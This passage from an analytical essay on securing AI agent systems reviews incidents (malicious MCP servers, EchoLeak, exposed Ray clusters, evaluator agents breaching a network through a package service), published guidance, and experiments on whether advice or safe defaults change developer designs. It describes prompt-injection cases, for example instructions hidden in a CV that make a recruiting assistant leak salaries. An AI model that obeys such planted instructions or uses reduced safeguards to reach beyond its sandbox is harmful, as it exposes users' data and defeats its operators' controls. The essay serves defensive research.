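The defence of stdio divides responsibility similarly, since both designs are safe only if someone else controls who can send commands. OX found more than 915 copies of Langflow on the public internet, although its developers designed it to run locally. Developers and operators evidently don't always keep software in the environment its designers intended.

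EchoLeak involved a new kind of attack on a famous product. It needed several safeguards to fail and did no known harm, whereas attackers exploited Ray's missing login, a very old kind of weakness, for years.

### Attacks in 2026

In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* reported that attackers had published malicious MCP servers disguised as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows, before the agent makes its first tool call, a fake server starts one program that steals data and another that tampers with copied text, a common way to replace a payment address.

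The timing means that the model cannot prevent the attack, however well its developers have trained it. A consent dialog would help only if the user recognized the command as suspicious, and someone who wants a trading tool expects to start one. OX's proposal to block risky programs would probably fail too, because the user is deliberately starting a new server. A sandbox without access to the clipboard or saved passwords could have prevented most of the harm, so design matters here. But people have hidden malware in useful-looking downloads for decades, and much of this attack would have worked without AI. The attackers also depended on GitHub hosting their files and on users trusting what they found there.

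The incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, described earlier, depended far more on AI, because the attackers were agents. A package service that the agents could not write to, and that fetched only approved packages, would have blocked the route they used, though they might have found another. Both the layout of the network and the evaluators' decision to reduce the agents' safeguards contributed to the breach.

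### The designs that nobody reports

Collections of incidents are weak evidence of how much design affects the risk, even when most of the incidents involve bad designs, because attacks that fail against secure designs are rarely reported. If a recruiting firm gives its AI CV reader no tools and an instruction hidden in a CV achieves nothing, nobody writes an article about it, and the firm may not even notice.

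Suppose 1,000 companies run AI assistants, 800 with a serious design flaw and 200 without. If attackers break into 1% of each group, they succeed at eight companies with the flaw and two without it. A researcher who studied only those ten break-ins would find the flaw in 80% of them, even though it made no difference to the risk. To learn anything about the flaw's effect, the researcher would also need to know how common it is among the companies that attackers did not break into. Nobody has published such a comparison for AI-based systems.

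Selection may also make failures caused by excessive permissions look rarer in published cases than they are. Oligo could find hijacked Ray machines partly because mining cryptocurrency uses a lot of computing power. An attacker who tricks an assistant into sending out one confidential document leaves much less evidence. The assistant has permission to read the document and send the message, so the logs may show nothing unusual.

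Design is also easy to blame in hindsight, because someone can nearly always name a sandbox or a permission check that would have stopped a break-in, even one that began with a coding error or a stolen password. The Ray case is stronger evidence than most because Anyscale had stated and defended the design decision before the attacks became public.

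## Whether guidance changes what developers build

Anyscale told Ray's operators to keep the software on a private network, but many exposed it anyway. These exposures don't show that advice is useless, because nobody counted the operators who read the warning and followed it. To test whether missing guidance causes flawed designs, researchers would have to compare developers with and without good advice. That comparison is easier to set up now than in early 2024 because much more advice is available.

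### Advice published since mid-2024

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the most concrete advice. They apply their patterns to ten products, including an email assistant, a CV screener and a coding agent. For each, they describe what the product has to do and what an attacker might control, then compare an unsafe design with safer ones. They also explain each pattern with an example, such as a chatbot that quotes car prices to customers, who may try to trick it into offering a large discount. In the safer version, the system turns the customer's question into a database query and then deletes the question, so the model never sees it while writing the quote. A developer with a similar product could almost copy this design.

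Few developers look for instructions in research papers, but official advice has begun to cite this paper, as David C does in the NCSC article, along with the paper that introduced CaMeL. The article also recommends Willison and Bista's rule, which limits a model to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The rule is specific enough for developers to implement, although the article doesn't explain how to record who wrote each text.

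David C's recommendations follow TS 104 223, a more general 2025 standard from the European standards body ETSI. The standard's 13 principles cover the whole life of an AI system, and one requirement is to give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems. A developer still has to work out which permissions those are and which part of the product should enforce the limit.

In December 2025, OWASP added a list of risks for agents to its earlier list for language model applications. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed, and OWASP (2025) calls the result "practical, actionable guidance". According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the new list introduces a principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only as much autonomy as it needs for safe, limited tasks. This goes further than least privilege, since a recruitment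 assistant, for example, may need to send email without needing to decide when to send it. The list also recommends strict input validation and human oversight. These principles are sound, but developers still have to decide how to connect a model to a mail function.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has planned more specific guidance. Its August 2025 *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposed fully specified sets of security measures for different uses of AI, including single agents and teams of agents. NIST chose to draft them one use at a time, and organizations may adopt as many or as few of the measures as they like. In January 2026, NIST released an outline for predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast and usually have no tools.

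NIST's work on agents has so far been more preliminary. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in a series of NIST blog posts, addresses one architectural problem, managing agents' identities. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. NIST wants the taxonomy to inform "future practice guides", which suggests its detailed advice on building agents is still some way off.

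Some of the new advice conflicts. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of 12 patterns for agents, includes Prompt Guard, which scans text for known signs of injection before the model reads it. David C warns against relying on this kind of filter. The catalogue recommends combining the filter with a sandbox for tools, but a developer in a hurry might build only the filter and think the problem is solved.

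Many developers may never read any of these publications. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,268 bugs in agents, reports that developers tend to take their problems to AI chat tools instead of public forums, where fewer people have experience with agents. Published advice may matter to these developers only if the AI tools include it in their answers.

### Experiments on ordinary software

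No published experiment appears to have tested whether architectural guidance changes how people build AI-based systems. Hossain and colleagues sorted the 85 papers in their review of agent security research into attacks, defences, frameworks and benchmarks, and a study of how developers respond to advice would fit none of these categories. The closest evidence on how developers respond to guidance comes from ordinary software.

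In *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), Acar, Backes and colleagues gave 54 student and professional Android developers security-related programming tasks under time pressure. One group could consult only the official Android documentation, another only books, a third only Stack Overflow, and the fourth any source. Developers restricted to Stack Overflow wrote significantly less secure code than those restricted to the official documentation or to books. But code written with the official documentation was significantly less likely to work than code written with Stack Overflow. Of the 139 Stack Overflow threads that participants opened, only 17% contained secure examples.

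Because the researchers assigned the sources each developer could use, the experiment is good evidence that sources affect the security of code. Developers got more of their programs running with Stack Overflow, which suggests why they might choose it even though it led to less secure code. They could also reject architectural advice for practical reasons, because most of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' patterns make an agent less capable. However, the tasks were short and involved individual pieces of code, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people design a whole system.

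The checklist study by Tuma and colleagues does concern design, but it had no comparison group. The six students overlooked about half of the flaws while using the checklist, and it is unknown whether they would have missed more without it. The study is more useful for showing why readers can struggle to apply advice. For about a quarter of the flaws that the students found or missed, they indicated that the design documents contained too little information to decide. One checklist entry was about whether the system prevented replay attacks, in which an attacker records a message and sends it again, but the students didn't know what replay attacks were. Tuma and colleagues propose removing the most technical questions and merging the 19 entries into nine.

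*Understanding security tactics in microservice APIs using annotated software architecture decomposition models* (Genfer, Serbout and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 60 students and ten industry experts identified and assessed the security features of two microservice systems with and without help. Those given help received architecture diagrams annotated with security information, along with numerical measures of the design. This made their answers significantly more accurate without requiring them to consult the documentation more often. Novices gained most from the diagrams, while senior developers could rely on their experience.

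The result for novices fits the argument about missing guidance, because people who know less should benefit more from guidance. But the diagrams described the systems participants were assessing, so they were far more specific than any general guideline could be. Participants also only had to understand someone else's design. A developer who can spot a missing check in a diagram may still leave one out when building a product to a deadline.

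### A paragraph of advice for coding tools

Many developers now have an AI tool write their programs, so advice can also go to the tool. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested such advice with specifications for 100 web applications, from a page that greets visitors by name to platforms with several kinds of user. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, each built every application twice. The two requests were identical except that one ended with a paragraph of security requirements, such as hashing passwords and preventing users from acting on other people's data. Automatic scanners examined all 400 applications.

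The paragraph reduced the number of problems the scanners reported per application by 35% (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%), from roughly 20 to 13, and it worked about equally well with both tools. The scanners reported 6,721 problems in total.

The guidance also changed the applications in ways nobody had asked for. They relied directly on about twice as many outside software packages, so the scanners found more high-severity problems in those packages, even though such problems fell by nearly half in the code the tools wrote. The tools also often added logins to applications that had no users, probably because the guidance required secure session cookies and strong password storage, which an application can't have without sessions and passwords. Advice that prescribes particular mechanisms can therefore add parts a product doesn't need, which developers then have to keep secure.

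This is the nearest thing to a trial of guidance for today's developers, but it is only indirect evidence about AI-based systems because the applications had no AI component. Scanners mainly detect coding errors, missing protections and vulnerable packages, and would not detect that a model has too many permissions. Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit the reported problems. A coding tool also follows a paragraph of instructions more reliably than a busy person follows a guideline. Earlier experiments on smaller pieces of code had mixed results. Andročec cites one, covering five models and four programming languages, in which security prompts did not significantly reduce the total number of vulnerabilities.

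*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) argues that developers get better results when they name exact security measures in their requests, such as adding a random "salt" to passwords before hashing them, but that most lack the experience to do so. They may also fail to notice missing measures afterwards. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) found that developers use AI-written code for security-sensitive tasks without checking it enough. The makers of coding tools could avoid both problems by adding security requirements to every request, but the advice would then be a default setting that developers would not need to read.

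### What developers say gets in the way

Developers have long described a lack of knowledge as one of several obstacles to security. In *"I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems"* (2021), Boenisch and colleagues surveyed machine learning practitioners and found fairly low awareness of security and privacy. Mink and colleagues (2023) then interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about why companies rarely defend their models against attacks. Participants cited a lack of educational resources, but also weak motivation within the company, difficulty judging the risk, and organizational goals that favoured other work.

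The most detailed recent account is *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All of them had tried to address risks in an AI agent. The table shows how many raised each obstacle. Most developers named more than one kind of obstacle, so the groups overlap.

| Obstacle | Developers out of 35 |
| --- | --- |
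| Safeguards take extra engineering work | 22 |
| Safeguards behave inconsistently | 17 |
| The risk seems to be another team's responsibility, or outside their role | 15 |
| Mature safeguards don't exist yet | 13 |
| Safeguards make the agent perform worse | 12 |
| Other business priorities come first | 10 |
| They have no good way to assess the risk | 10 |
| Established guidance, expertise or clear responsibilities are lacking | 9 |
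| There is too little time | 9 |

Some developers complained about missing guidance. One said you had to "learn on your own" with "zero resources available", and another said there were few senior colleagues with experience of agents. But more than twice as many developers mentioned the engineering work. A team that knows which safeguard it needs can still put it off, and one developer said their team had built other features first because its capacity was limited.

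The counts could understate how much knowledge matters, because people can't easily report a gap they don't know they have. A developer who has never heard of the confused deputy problem won't complain about the lack of advice on it. Some of the other complaints may also be partly about knowledge. The 17 developers who found safeguards inconsistent pointed out that many of the safeguards were language models, such as a second agent that checks the first. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues and the NCSC both recommend checks in ordinary code, which don't have this inconsistency. The developers may not have known about such checks, or may have decided they would restrict the agent too much.

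Several teams were already using designs that resemble the published advice. Fifteen developers had restricted their agents, for example to predetermined actions or fixed response formats. One team prevented its agent from combining a confidential sales database with Google Search, an example of separating capabilities that are dangerous together. Lee and colleagues do not report whether the teams found these ideas in published guidance or worked them out themselves.

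All 35 developers worked for one company and had experience with risks in agents, so developers elsewhere may know less. The interviews also covered problems such as inaccurate answers and slow responses, so a complaint about engineering work may not have been about security. The counts are of obstacles that developers mentioned, and they cannot establish which ones caused insecure designs.

People who know a lot about security also build agents with few limits. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reviewed 100 papers on agents for security work, such as finding vulnerabilities. Of these agents, 95% could run without any human involvement. Only 13% had a separate layer of safeguards, and 13%, which may include some of the same agents, included a step for human review. But many of the agents were research prototypes, whose builders wanted to show what an agent could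 do and may have run it only where it could cause little harm.

### Safe defaults instead of advice

Eykholt and colleagues draw a different lesson from their tests of commercial agents. They argue that the ways to attack an agent have become too complex for typical developers to understand, and that researchers should supply "plug-and-play" tools rather than just demand secure development. One such tool would be a hardened sandbox that a developer can add with a simple call. A developer could then isolate an agent properly without being an expert in prompt injection.

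The decline of SQL injection, which David C attributes partly to better defaults, offers some evidence that safer defaults can improve security. When a web framework builds parameterised queries automatically, programmers are protected even if they have never heard of the attack. A login enabled by default could have similarly protected people running Ray.

Defaults also address some of the obstacles the IBM developers described. A ready-made sandbox reduces the engineering work, whereas a guideline only explains what work to do. The sandbox also settles who is responsible for at least one safeguard, because its maker has to maintain it. Developers under time pressure, like those in the Android experiment, will often use whatever gets the program running, so they have less reason to replace a safe version that already runs.

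But a sandbox can't replace all the design decisions a product needs. In the recruiting product, the model leaks salaries through a database search and a mail function that the firm connected on purpose. Sandboxing the model's code wouldn't stop this as long as both functions remained available. Someone who knows what the product is for has to decide that a model reading strangers' CVs should not have both. Eykholt and colleagues themselves recommend access rules that depend on the user, the task and the sensitivity of the data. A toolmaker could provide the code to enforce such rules, but would not know what the rules should be for each product.

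People also turn defaults off or change them badly. OpenClaw lets users set rules for the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool, and these rules override each other in complicated ways. Eykholt and colleagues warn that users may loosen the rules or write ones that don't match what they meant. An automatic audit can miss a rule that doesn't match what the user meant, because nothing is wrong with the rule as written.

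Eykholt and colleagues also have not shown that plug-and-play tools work better than advice. They found in tests that two development teams had made serious mistakes, which either tools or advice might have prevented. The makers of a sandbox also need to know how to design one, and they may leave it off by default, as Nanobot's developers did. Guidance may therefore do the most good when it reaches the relatively few people who maintain widely used frameworks, because one well-informed decision by them can protect thousands of products whose developers never read the guidance.

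### A study that could separate the explanations

An experiment could compare advice and defaults directly by having developers build the recruiting assistant. All of them would get the same language model, list of features and deadline, and the researchers would assign them at random to one of four groups:

- The first group gets an ordinary framework and no security advice.
- The second gets the same framework and a short design guide, with a worked example of a similar product.
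- The third gets no advice but a framework with safe defaults. It runs code in a sandbox, and it blocks email and staff records once the model has read outside text, unless the developer changes the setting.
- The fourth gets both the guide and the safer framework.

To judge the designs, testers could replace the language model with a program that always follows hidden instructions, then check whether instructions in an applicant's CV can make the assistant leak the salaries. This would keep the model's resistance to attacks from affecting the result. They would also have to check that the assistant still does its job, since one that can't send any email would be secure but of no use. A short test of each developer's knowledge would help distinguish people who didn't know about the danger from people who knew and built the unsafe version anyway.

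The explanations predict different results:

| If the main cause is | The guide alone would | Safe defaults alone would |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing knowledge | Make far more designs safe | Help, unless developers disable protections they don't understand |
| Lack of time or incentive | Improve test scores but hardly change the designs | Make far more designs safe, because safety takes no extra work |
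| Conflict between safety and the product's purpose | Change little | Change little, because developers would switch the protections off |

The study would have to be larger than the earlier ones. If the guide left 60% of designs open to the attack and safe defaults left 40%, the researchers would need about 95 developers in each of those two groups, or 380 across all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Genfer and colleagues had 70 participants, and professional developers are expensive to recruit for a task that might take days.

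Researchers could first run a cheaper version by adapting Andročec's method. Coding agents would build a hundred different AI-based systems under the same four conditions, and the testers would look for dangerous combinations of permissions as well as the problems that scanners report. This would measure how the agents respond to advice and defaults, which matters if they write most of the code. But it could not show whether a human team would skip a safeguard to meet a deadline.

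Framework maintainers could also run a trial on real products. They could switch a sandbox on by default for a randomly chosen half of new projects and show the other half a guide to setting it up. After six months, they could count how many projects in each half were using it. Comparing break-ins would take far more projects, because successful attacks on any one project are probably rare.
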